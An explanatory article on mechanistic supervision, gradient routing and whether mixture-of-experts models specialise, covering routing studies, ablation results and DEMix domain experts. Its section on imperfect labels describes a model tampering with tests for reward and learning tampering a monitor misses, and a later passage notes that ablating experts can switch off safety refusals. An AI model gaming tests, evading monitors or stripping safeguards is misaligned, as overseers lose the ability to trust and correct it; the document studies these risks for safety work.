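# Mechanistic supervision: training chosen parts of a neural network to learn chosen behaviours

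## What does it mean to supervise a network's internals instead of its outputs?

Mechanistic supervision is a family of methods for training neural networks in which labelled data determines which part of a network learns something, or how that part computes it. Ordinary training supervises only the outputs. A developer scores what the network produces, and an algorithm adjusts the whole network to improve the score. The main method of mechanistic supervision is gradient routing, which confines the changes from each training example to chosen parts of the network. Most of the interest comes from AI safety, where a developer may want to remove a dangerous ability from a finished model, or may be unable to tell good behaviour from bad reliably during training.

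### How a network learns

A neural network takes in numbers (the pixels of an image, or codes for pieces of text), multiplies and adds them in successive layers, and produces an output. The numbers it multiplies by are called its parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

Training changes a network's parameters a little at a time. After a forward pass, a formula called the loss compares the output with the desired one and returns a number that is larger the worse the output was. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter were changed slightly on its own. It uses backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers. To lower the loss, the program replaces each parameter w with w − η·∂L/∂w,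 where L is the loss and η sets the step size, then repeats the process with the next examples. Reinforcement learning has no desired output to compare with, so training instead adjusts the parameters to increase a reward given for the network's behaviour.

This procedure doesn't determine how a network's weights divide up a computation, as an example with two weights shows. Let the input x pass through w₁ and then w₂, so that the output is w₂w₁x, and let the loss for a target y be ½(w₂w₁x − y)². Backpropagation gives a gradient of (w₂w₁x − y)·w₂x for the first weight and (w₂w₁x − y)·w₁x for the second. If the target is always 6x, the loss is zero for weights of 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or 60 and 0.1, so it doesn't favour any of these pairs. Nobody chooses the pair either, since each weight's update depends on the current value of the other, and the final pair depends on the initial weights.

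Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out in full for two-layer linear networks, where the two weights become matrices W₁ and W₂. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output the same for every input but changes the hidden representation, the numbers that pass between the layers. The choice of representation is almost completely free. For a task of placing items in a hierarchy, they picked a perfect solution whose hidden representations form the shape of an elephant. A network must use representations that reflect the task if it has to tolerate random noise in its parameters, but not if it only has to get the outputs right or generalise well.

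*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the activity of every hidden neuron can be viewed as a picture. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search, the other from standard gradient training on the finished image. The evolved network was fairly orderly inside, while the other had split single concepts into disconnected pieces and tangled those pieces with unrelated ones. These are toy networks, and the paper presents the idea that large models are disorganised in the same way as a hypothesis. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker, general point that is hard to dispute: a feature is in the trained network because it lowered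 the loss, and training does not distinguish between two features that lower it equally.

### Submodules, ablation and experts

A submodule is any part of a network that a developer singles out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the usual candidates: neurons, attention heads (the components that carry information from one position in a text to another) and other learned parameters. A submodule can also be a block that the developer adds for the purpose. Ablation means switching a submodule off, normally by setting its outputs or parameters to zero, and running the rest of the network. If the network then loses one ability and keeps the others, that ability depended on the submodule. There is no particular reason to expect this result after ordinary training, because the loss does not reward keeping an ability in one place.

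Some networks have separate parts by design. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a single subnetwork with several parallel ones (the experts), and a small router determines which of them process each piece of input. The layer's output is a weighted sum, Σ gᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. The router usually learns from the same loss as the rest of the network, so the experts again divide the work in whatever way happens to lower the loss. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar layer, but replaces the learned weights with switches of 0 or 1 that depend on the label of the data. For example, text labelled as virology switches on the virology module. The developer therefore knows in advance what each module is for, and can ablate it later by leaving its switch at 0.

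### Two definitions

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, define mechanistic supervision as "the use of data to exert targeted influence over neural network internals". Behavioural supervision, by contrast, trains a network only through a loss or reward computed from its outputs. They start from the idea that safety may not require a complete understanding of a network, because control over a few properties, such as hazardous knowledge or the capacity to deceive, might be enough. Specifying the internals by hand is probably infeasible, so this control has to come from data.

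A year later, *Selective modularity* (Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler, 2025) set out a research agenda for networks in which a few safety-relevant functions have their own compartments and ordinary learning shapes the rest. It defines mechanistic supervision more narrowly, as using labelled data to influence a model's internals "without changing the training loss". Relabelling or removing training data counts as changing the objective. Under this definition, data filtering, which leaves unwanted examples out of training, is not mechanistic supervision, even though it affects the network's internals.

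The two definitions classify interchange intervention training differently. This method comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The developer draws a causal graph, a small diagram of the steps the network should follow to reach its answer, and pairs each step with a group of neurons. During training, the program records the values of the chosen neurons on one input, then pastes them in while the network processes a second input. Making the same swap in the graph gives the answer the network should output. Training adds any mismatch to the loss as an extra term. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) writes the total loss as L_total = L_task + λ·L_IIT, where λ sets the weight of the extra term.

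The smallest example in the 2021 paper is a network that computes whether two inputs a and b are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). In the graph, one step holds a and another holds b. In the network, one hidden neuron computes 0.45a + 0.05b, the other computes 0.05a + 0.5b, and the answer is "true" if their sum exceeds 1. The network answers all four possible inputs correctly. But a swap can combine the first neuron's value from the input (true, false), which is 0.45, with the second's from (false, true), which is 0.5. The same swap in the graph sets both a and b to true, so the graph answers "true", while the network's sum is 0.95, so it answers "false". The network's answer matches the graph's on 81.25% of the 32 possible swaps. A single update on one such swap raises this to 100% without changing the answers to the four ordinary inputs, so output accuracy can't distinguish the network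 before the update from the network after it.

The difference can matter when the inputs change. Geiger and colleagues also trained an image network on grids of four handwritten digits, where the top-left digit indicates which of the other three the network has to name. The training set left out certain digits in certain positions, and the test set included them. With ordinary training, the network scored 99.1% on the training set and 0% on the test. With interchange intervention training, it scored 93.9% on the test. Some of this gain was possible without supervising the network's internals, since cutting up the training images and recombining them into new examples gave 90.9%.

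This is mechanistic supervision by the 2024 definition, because pairs of inputs and a graph shape what particular neurons compute, but not by the 2025 definition, because the loss has a new term. *Patterning* (2026) describes another method that the 2025 definition excludes, which steers a network's internal structure by changing the mix of training data at the right point in training. Gradient routing satisfies both definitions, since it changes which parameters an example updates and leaves the loss unchanged. The 2025 restriction has a practical basis. Fel and colleagues found that when a penalty in the loss depends on a reading of the network's internals, training can move the penalized concept to where the reading no longer detects it.

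### The argument from imperfect labels

That failure is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The argument for not changing the loss applies the same law to labels.

Labels for bad behaviour are always incomplete, and the gaps are seldom random. Cloud and colleagues point out that the hardest tasks may also be the hardest to label, and that a model may detect whether anyone can check it. Suppose a model writes programs and earns 1 point whenever a program passes its tests. Honest work passes half the time, earning 0.5 on average, while tampering with the tests always earns 1. A monitor (a classifier that flags bad behaviour) catches one kind of tampering and misses another.

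Deducting a point for every attempt the monitor flags trains the model to tamper in ways the monitor misses. Training reinforces whatever scores highest, and with this penalty, detected tampering scores 0, honest work scores 0.5, and undetected tampering still scores 1. Discarding the flagged attempts is little better. The model learns nothing from them, but undetected tampering still scores higher than honest work.

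Suppose instead that the flag has no effect on the score and only determines which parameters an attempt may change. Tampering then scores 1 whether or not the monitor catches it. The model will probably learn to tamper, because tampering is rewarded, but it gets no extra reward for tampering in ways the monitor misses. The method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this property, using the monitor to determine which parameters to update and never as part of the reward. After training, the developer deletes the part of the network that was trained on the flagged attempts. Turner (2024), in a talk titled *Gradient Routing*, summarized the strategy as "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

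*Selective modularity* compares this to a teacher who can detect only some of the cheating in a class. The teacher can act against the cheats caught at the midterms or save the anti-cheating measures for the final exam. If cheating benefits students and they can make it a little harder to detect each time, acting early pushes them towards cheating that nobody detects. Waiting avoids this pressure but gives the teacher less influence over how the class behaves in the meantime. *Selective modularity* treats the best balance as an open question, which seems right, because penalising what a very good monitor detects may do more good than harm.

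A further argument does not depend on the model exploiting anything. Capabilities can be entangled, meaning that learning one brings much of another with it. Cloud and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, where much of the necessary knowledge is ordinary biology. A narrow filter on the training data may leave enough general biology for the model to work out the rest, and a filter wide enough to prevent that would ruin the model as a biology assistant. In a small experiment, they trained a network to compress and rebuild images of the digits 0 to 4, and the compressed codes also supported good reconstructions of 5 to 9, which the network had never seen. Filtering out the data for an ability therefore does not guarantee that the model won't acquire it. They hope routing could isolate a smaller set of abilities for removal, but concede that removing one ability may unavoidably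 damage those entangled with it.

This works only if the unwanted behaviour collects in the part that the developer will delete, and the scores can't guarantee that. In the method of Ward and colleagues, a tampering attempt that the monitor misses is treated like any other attempt, so it updates both the part to be kept and the part to be deleted. The parameters to be kept therefore learn from missed attempts but never from flagged ones, just as they would if the developer had filtered out the flagged attempts. Routing can do better than filtering only if the other part, which is running at the same time, already produces the behaviour and so leaves little for the rest of the network to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It is plausible, but only experiments can show how far it holds.

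The network also has to work once the part is removed, which the argument about labels does not guarantee. *Selective modularity* acknowledges that supervising internals is cruder than supervising behaviour, and that the structure intended to make a model safer may reduce performance too much or may not help with safety at all.

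## Do the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialise by themselves?

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are separate parts of the network, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. Experts come to differ from one another without labels, but the differences seldom follow the subjects a developer would name, and how large they look depends heavily on what one measures. If ordinary training did give every expert its own subject, a developer could remove virology by finding and deleting the virology expert, with no need to supervise the internals.

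### Which experts learn from a token

Running every expert on every token (a word or part of a word) would be expensive, so current models run only the few that the router scores highest. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, write the standard layer as

gᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ(x))

y = Σ gᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the largest gᵢ(x)

Here x is the network's current representation of the token, hᵢ(x) is the router's score for expert i, and the exponentials turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, runs 2 of the 8 experts in each layer. OLMoE, a fully open research model, runs 8 of 64, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128.

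Suppose a layer has four experts, the router scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1 for some token, and k is 2. The weights come to 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the output is 0.64·E₁(x) + 0.24·E₂(x). Experts 3 and 4 don't run, and their weight in the sum is zero, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, note in their own description of the layer. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the parameters θᵢ of an expert:

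∂L/∂θᵢ = gᵢ(x)·(∂Eᵢ/∂θᵢ)ᵀ·∂L/∂y

When an expert's weight is zero, the whole product is zero, so experts 3 and 4 learn nothing from this token. The token counts 2.7 times as heavily for expert 1 as for expert 2. An ordinary mixture-of-experts layer therefore does something close to gradient routing, because it confines each token's update to a few blocks of parameters. However, the router chooses the blocks, and labels don't influence its choice. The attention layers, which all tokens share, learn from every token.

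The router's early choices tend to reinforce themselves. At the start of training, the differences between the experts' scores are mostly random. An expert that processes a token gets slightly better at similar tokens, so its output reduces the loss more, and training raises its score for those tokens. An expert that isn't chosen doesn't improve, and the router gets no signal that it would have done better, because its output never entered the sum. Without intervention, a few experts tend to end up processing nearly all the tokens while the others are barely trained, which Lasy and colleagues describe as a key difficulty in training these models.

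### Why even use is not specialisation

Developers usually prevent this collapse by adding a load-balancing loss. A common form is

L_balance = α·N·Σᵢ fᵢ·Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i processes, Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives it, and α is a small constant. Take four experts with k = 1. If every token goes to expert 1 and the average weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss is α·4·(1 × 0.7) = 2.8α. If tokens and weights spread evenly, it is α·4·(4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = α. The gradient with respect to Pᵢ is α·N·fᵢ, so the busiest expert gets the strongest push downwards.

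The balancing loss does not depend on the content of the tokens. For example, a model with two experts might process a text that is half virology and half poetry. One router could send all the virology to expert 1 and all the poetry to expert 2, while another could ignore the subject and alternate between the experts token by token. Each expert processes half of the tokens under either router, so the balancing loss is α in both cases. Deleting expert 1 would remove the virology processing from the first network, but it would remove half of the processing for each subject from the second.

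The balancing loss can even work against division by subject. If a batch contains only virology, the router that separates the subjects uses only one expert and incurs a loss of nearly 2α, while the alternating router still incurs α. Lasy and colleagues argue that this happens in practice, since one document mostly stays on one subject and a small batch contains few documents. It is unclear how strong this argument is, because OLMoE's batches hold 4 million tokens, which is surely enough for a wide mix of subjects unless the training program balances the load over smaller slices.

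Once established, the division of tokens among experts seems to persist without the balancing loss. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that fine-tuning without it did not substantially change how much each expert was used.

### Routing by subject

The simplest test for specialisation is to feed a model text on different subjects and count how often the router selects each expert. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) includes an early count of this kind on The Pile, a large collection of text sorted by source. At every layer, the distribution over experts was very similar for ArXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of mathematics exercises had a marginally different distribution. More clearly, the router often sent neighbouring tokens to the same experts. Lasy and colleagues repeated the analysis on newer models and again found that each expert received tokens from each source in close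 proportion to that source's share of the collection.

Grammar has a stronger influence on routing. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) measures what share of each part of speech goes to the experts that receive the most of it. On average, this share exceeded an even spread by about 25% in Mixtral and 36% in OLMoE. In one layer of another model, Phi-3.5-MoE, the experts that received the most punctuation handled 84.5% of it, compared with 12.5% under an even spread. Routers therefore do sort tokens, but sorting by part of speech is useless for finding experts in a subject such as virology.

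Models that also process images are a partial exception. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, compared the internal representations that the router uses. Representations of text tokens grouped better by part of speech than by subject, but those of small patches of medical scans, mathematical figures and satellite images grouped by subject. Subject explained the grouping of image patches better than colour or position in the image did.

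In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the most sceptical account of routing. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains, such as physics, law and the humanities. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weights and listed the k experts with the highest averages. They compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts that two lists share divided by the number that appear on either.

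The similarity averaged 0.87 in all three models. For scale, two lists of eight that share seven experts have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78, and two random lists from OLMoE's 64 experts would share about one. Within these lists, Wang and colleagues identified a "standing committee" of one to five experts per layer that rank consistently high across the domains. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the total routing weight. OLMoE's committees received less, between 14.5% and 44%.

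The design probably exaggerates the overlap. Wang and colleagues read the router's weights at the last token of each question, and the last token of an exam prompt is likely to be much the same in physics as in law. They also tried ordinary web text in ten languages on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and again found small, heavily used groups, so the concentration is not specific to exams. But the members of those groups changed. In six of the 14 layers for which they list committees on both kinds of text, the two committees have no expert in common, and in the other eight they share one. Membership also depends on the number of active experts. When they reduced that number from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39% of the original committee members remained. A few experts evidently dominate each layer for a given kind of text, but "domain-invariant" seems too strong a description.

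Every study of this sort has a further limit. Routing weights show which experts a token went to, but not what those experts did with it. An expert that receives the same share of every subject could still treat each subject differently.

### Many small topics in one expert

Lasy and colleagues examined the tokens routed to individual experts. They began by noting that text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. These topics could be related (anatomy, diseases and surgery, for example), giving the expert a recognisable domain, or they could be unrelated.

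Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the topics. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person can describe what many of these features represent. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted its selection, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single domain would have all 20 features in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over 16.6 clusters on average.

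Experts averaged 10.8 clusters each in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at the deepest layer tested in each model. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components. Experts are therefore somewhat more coherent than chance but far from specialising in one domain. Part of the spread may come from the procedure, which assigns each feature to at most one expert. If several experts respond to a group of related features, the procedure could divide that group among them.

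These odd combinations plausibly arise because two topics that often occur together would interfere if the same parameters had to handle both at once. Preprocessor directives and spices almost never share a passage, so one expert can apply a different computation to each with little interference. If this is right, the loss favours putting unlike things together, and a larger training run would not necessarily produce tidier experts. A much larger number of experts might. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which routing became easier to interpret as the number of experts grew, but that work used more experts than leading open models do.

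These features only partly predict when an expert is selected. Lasy and colleagues turned them into written descriptions and had a language model predict from the descriptions when each expert would be active. The predictions had F1 scores of 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, and always answering "active" would have scored 0.26. Even where the features do predict selection, this does not establish that the expert does anything useful with them.

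### Narrow jobs in the late layers

Herbst and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion by examining experts' outputs. They measured the size of an expert's contribution, gᵢ(x)·‖Eᵢ(x)‖, collected the 20 passages where it was largest, and asked a language model for a one-sentence label. They also applied the matrix that the model uses at the end to choose the next token to the expert's output, to see which tokens the expert makes more likely.

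Many of the labels describe narrow tasks. An expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for scientific papers. One in an early layer completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B handles the administrative geography of Iran. A few labels describe something closer to a domain, such as the label for an OLMoE expert that works mostly on patents and legal documents.

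To measure specialisation without relying on labels, Herbst and colleagues sorted the model's vocabulary into groups, from 10 broad ones to 5,000 narrow ones, and calculated how far the tokens each expert promotes depart from the average for its layer. A score of 0 means no departure. Suppose an expert promotes biology words exactly as often as the layer average, but all of them are about bees. It scores zero if biology is a single group and well above zero if bees have their own group. In OLMoE, scores rose sharply in the late layers, and narrow groups gave much higher scores than broad ones. Herbst and colleagues conclude that late experts perform specific tasks rather than cover domains.

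Some of that gap comes from how the score is calculated. Splitting a group in two can raise this kind of score but can't lower it, so narrow groups would score higher than broad ones even if the experts specialised only loosely. The narrow groups here are not exact subdivisions of the broad ones, but the tendency should be the same. The method is also unreliable in the early layers, where an expert's output is still far from determining a word.

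Herbst and colleagues' labels scored above 0.8 for most experts, but when Lasy and colleagues tested the same procedure on OLMoE, it scored only 0.31, slightly worse than a simple table of each expert's most frequent tokens. Herbst and colleagues tested each label on ten passages in which the expert was highly active and ten in which other experts were, a mix in which always answering "active" already scores 0.67. Lasy and colleagues sampled from everything the expert processes and required a closer match. The labels seem to fit the passages in which an expert is most active but miss most of what it otherwise processes.

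Herbst and colleagues also checked whether the labels predict behaviour. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, they wrote new sentences designed to activate the expert and measured how much it contributed to a particular next word. In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors. Since only eight experts run on each token, this mainly confirms that the router selected it. That is still a real success for the label, but it doesn't show that the model needed the expert to produce the word.

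### Domain neurons inside shared experts

An expert is itself a network with hundreds or thousands of neurons, and those neurons need not all do the same work. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every neuron in the experts of six models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

I = ‖w‖·√(Σₜ (p(t)·a(t))²)

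For each token t, p(t) is the router's weight for the neuron's expert and a(t) is the neuron's activity. w is the vector of the neuron's outgoing connections, and ‖w‖ is its length. They calculated the scores for nine kinds of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and kept the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

The sets of neurons picked out using two separate samples from the same domain overlapped by 58–74%, depending on the model. Sets from different domains overlapped by 15–24%, and random sets would overlap by about 6%. After allowing for how many neurons each expert supplied, the overlap within a domain was still 22 to 40 percentage points higher than chance, so the router choosing the same experts twice doesn't fully explain it.

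The neurons exclusive to a domain are also concentrated in certain experts. Zhou and colleagues call an expert enriched for a domain if it holds more of that domain's exclusive neurons than its overall count would predict. In OLMoE, 17% of experts were enriched for a typical domain, and they held 72% of its exclusive neurons. The router also sent them a larger share of that domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens, by 13.5 percentage points. The gap was 26 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B but under 4 in the older Qwen1.5 model. So subject does influence routing, and Mixtral may show almost no pattern partly because it has only eight large experts per layer.

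A neuron that contributes a lot to an output may still be unnecessary, because other neurons may supply or cancel the same signal. However, Zhou and colleagues report ablations showing that the model relies on a domain's top neurons. They also pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B by deleting half of its expert neurons. When they kept the neurons that scored highest across eleven domains, the remaining model solved 4% of the problems in a test of short Python programs. When they instead scored the neurons on five domains of text-generation tasks, it solved 66.8%. Programming ability can evidently depend on which neurons remain, but here it was lost as a side effect of pruning, in a model that had also lost much else.

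### Switching experts off

Ablation comes closest to measuring what a developer wants to know, and its results vary widely. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removes the experts with the highest routing weights from one layer of OLMoE at a time, over 500 token positions of Wikipedia text. In five of the six tested layers, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083, equivalent to an 8% drop in the probability of the correct token. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431, equivalent to a 35% drop. Even there, the loss hardly changed for the typical token, and large increases on a minority of tokens raised the average. An expert's routing weight is thus a poor guide to how much removing it will raise the loss.

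Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they masked the standing committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and let the remaining experts take over. Correct exam answers fell from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so a model that scores 3% has probably lost the ability to answer in the expected form, whether or not it has lost knowledge. Wang and colleagues did not systematically compare the committee with random experts or experts used equally often, so the damage may not be specific to the committee.

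The models and tests differ too much to say exactly why the two results disagree. Part of the reason could be that an exam answer depends on a few critical tokens, while an average over running text includes many easy ones. Neither experiment tested whether removing an expert takes away one subject and leaves the others intact.

### How the findings fit together

An invented example shows how one expert could fit all of these descriptions. Suppose an expert processes 12% of the tokens in every subject and mostly promotes closing punctuation. It has no speciality when measured by routing share, but a very narrow one when measured by the tokens it promotes. Its neurons divide by subject, with some active at the end of chemical formulas and others at the end of legal citations. Deleting the expert has little effect because a second active expert also promotes closing punctuation and compensates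 for the loss.

Something like this may occur in OLMoE. Herbst and colleagues describe expert 17 in the last layer as closing LaTeX brackets. The committee that Wang and colleagues found in the last layer also includes an expert numbered 17, which ranks highly for subjects from law to biology. If both groups used the same release of the model and numbered its experts the same way, the label and the committee membership each partly describe the same expert.

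### Could a developer delete a capability by picking an expert?

Experts probably don't specialise by themselves in a broad capability such as virology. The enriched experts in OLMoE are about 11 of the 64 in each layer. Deleting all of them would leave more than a quarter of a domain's exclusive neurons in place, along with the neurons it shares with other domains. It would also destroy whatever else those 11 experts do. Deleting only one would leave far more of the domain intact.

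Narrower behaviours may be easier targets. Lasy and colleagues cite a study in which ablating a small set of experts reliably switched a model's safety refusals on or off. In another study they cite, a model kept most of its coding performance after losing half of its experts. They point out that such results show that an expert contributes to a behaviour, but not that it does nothing else. The refusal result also shows a security risk, because anyone who can find the experts behind a safeguard can remove the safeguard.

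Marsili and colleagues used the router's parameters alone to identify the medical, mathematical and satellite-image experts in multimodal models, then fine-tuned those experts and froze the others. This matched or exceeded full fine-tuning while updating 22–47% of the parameters. The result is good evidence that selected experts can learn new material on a subject, but it doesn't show that the model's existing knowledge of the subject was only in those experts. Removing them would only remove that knowledge if it were stored nowhere else. A developer who wants one expert to hold a named capability would do better to assign data to it by label during training than to search for the expert afterwards.

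## What happens when each expert is assigned its own data?

When a developer assigns each domain to an expert by label, the experts specialise, and switching one off removes most of what the model learned about its domain. But an expert that trains only on a small domain performs poorly, because it also has to learn ordinary language from that domain alone. In other methods, more of the division between experts is learned during training. These methods can produce more cleanly specialised experts than ordinary routers do, but the developer can't say in advance what any one expert will be for.

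### One expert per domain

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, trained language models on eight collections of text: news sentences, news articles, computer science papers, medical papers, US court opinions, web pages, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. They replaced every feedforward layer (the part of a language model that processes each token separately) with eight experts, one per collection. A document's collection is its label d, which fixes the router's weights:

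gⱼ(x) = 1 if j = d, otherwise 0

Training on a court opinion therefore updates the legal expert in every layer and none of the other experts. It also updates the attention layers and the token embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens), which all eight domains share. The router has no learned parameters and can't learn to send most tokens to a few experts, so DEMix doesn't need a load-balancing loss. The developer knows each expert's role before training starts, provided the labels are right, because a mislabelled document trains the wrong expert.

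Every domain got an equal share of the training, although the collections ranged from 0.7 billion to 25 billion words. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion were active on any one document. It trained slightly faster than an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters, because the processors only had to synchronise each expert within its own domain.

Gururangan and colleagues measured the results in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 14 means that predicting the next token is as hard for the model as guessing among 14 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The table gives averages for the smallest and largest models, on new text from the eight training collections and on text from eight collections not used in training, such as tweets, contracts and computer code.

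| Model | Known domains, 125M active | Known domains, 1.3B active | New domains, 125M active | New domains, 1.3B active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 20.6 | 13.8 | 25.9 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary, equal data per domain | 19.9 | 13.6 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| Ordinary, equal data, domain named at the start of each text | 19.2 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 18.0 |
| DEMix, one expert | 18.4 | 13.8 | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| DEMix, weighted mixture of experts | 17.8 | 13.4 | 21.4 | 17.0 |

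On known domains, DEMix helped the small model a lot and the large one very little. At the larger size, an ordinary model given the domain's name at the start of each text matched the best DEMix result with less than a fifth of the total parameters. These results are averages, and some domains got worse. Using only the assigned expert lowered the large model's perplexity on computer science papers from 13.5 to 12.2, but raised it on Reddit comments from 28.4 to 30.6. Gururangan and colleagues attribute such losses to overlap, since Reddit comments, web pages and news articles resemble much other text and a model gains from learning them together with the rest.

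### Text without a label

The last row of the table comes from a method for text whose domain nobody has specified. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each domain is, and weights the experts accordingly:

gⱼ = p(text so far | j)·p(j) / Σᵢ p(text so far | i)·p(i)

Here p(text so far | j) is the probability the model assigns to the text when it uses expert j, and p(j) is a prior estimate of how common domain j is. Suppose there are two experts, equally likely at the start, and the text so far is three times as probable under the medical expert as under the news expert. The medical expert then gets a weight of 0.75 and the news expert 0.25. The best version of the method estimated p(j) from about 100,000 tokens of the same kind of text.

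The estimated weights show how rough the labels are. Even Reddit comments were weighted only about 80% to Reddit, with 11% to web pages and 8% to news articles. On unfamiliar text, the experts need to be mixed. The large model did clearly worse than an ordinary model (21.1 against 17.8) when it used only the best single expert for each new collection, while the mixture did about as well as an ordinary model trained with equal data from each domain.

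### Removing a domain

To remove a domain, Gururangan and colleagues switched off its expert in every layer of the smallest model and mixed the other seven. For comparison, they retrained the model from scratch without the domain, replacing it with out-of-copyright books. Removing the legal expert raised perplexity on court opinions from 8.9 to 20.9, and the retrained model scored 22.7. Averaged over the eight domains, removing the expert raised perplexity from 18.2 to 28.5, and retraining gave 30.6.

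These figures are close, but the model keeps some of what it learned from the domain after the expert is removed. In six of the domains, the increase in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) from removal was between 71% (medical papers) and 91% (court opinions) of the increase from retraining. The attention layers and embeddings had trained on the removed text, and probably account for much of the difference. On web pages and news articles, removal raised the loss more than retraining did, perhaps because the retrained model could use an expert for books instead.

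Removing an expert doesn't harm performance on the other domains if each document uses only its own expert, because the removed expert never processed documents from those domains. Gururangan and colleagues caution, though, that switching off an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten the domain. Perplexity measured straight after removal also doesn't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore performance on that domain.

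### Why small domains do badly

The design has a weakness that doesn't show when the experts get equal shares of training. Roland and colleagues tested DEMix on two million short children's stories in 48 topics. They made four topics separate domains and pooled the other 44. If the topics are equally common, each small domain has about 2% of the stories and the pool has 92%.

Roland and colleagues scored each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A model with a ratio of 0.25 is only as good as an ordinary model stopped a quarter of the way through training. DEMix scored 0.18 on the small topics it was supposed to keep and 0.25 on the pool. Their own design, which adds small modules to a feedforward core that runs on all text, scored 0.95 and 0.94.

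They attribute this to DEMix having no such core. An expert starts with random parameters and gets no gradient from other domains. Grammar, common words and the usual shape of a story are much the same in all 48 topics, but each expert has to learn them separately from its own stories. If a core that trains on all the topics handles them, a module only has to learn what is specific to its own topic.

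A result in *DEMix Layers* supports this explanation. To add an expert for a new domain, Gururangan and colleagues copied the most similar existing expert and trained only the copy. With 1,500 papers on language processing, about a million words in total, this worked better than updating a whole ordinary model. A small collection can therefore be enough when the expert starts as a copy of a trained one. Adding eight experts this way lowered the large model's perplexity on the new domains from 17.0 to 12.5, without raising it on the old ones.

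The lack of a core explains the low score on the small topics better than the low score on the pool, which had plenty of data. The pool score may be low because DEMix, as Roland and colleagues ran it, doesn't support several experts being active at once. A model set up to keep one small topic may therefore have had to process the pool with that topic's expert.

DEMix also scored only 0.26 on the topics it was supposed to lose, far below the 0.77 of Roland and colleagues' design. However, it did no better on the topics it was supposed to keep, so the low score reflects poor performance overall. A low score on removed topics is weak evidence of successful removal unless the model also scores high on the rest.

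### Tokens that belong to no domain

DEMix sends each whole document to one expert, although much of any document has little to do with its subject. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with data where the right division is unusually clear. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, including German, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The models had a single mixture-of-experts layer with 32 experts, four of which ran on each token, so every language could have four experts of its own.

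Even here, digits, punctuation and names appear in every language. To identify such tokens, Falke and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a token's language from the token alone, because with context it could have labelled a comma as Thai from the surrounding words. The classifier was right 79% of the time. They counted the tokens it classified correctly with high confidence as language-specific and the rest as generic. Their reference router restricts each language-specific token to its language's four experts by setting the scores of the other 28 to minus infinity. Generic tokens can go to any expert, and the router learns where to send them.

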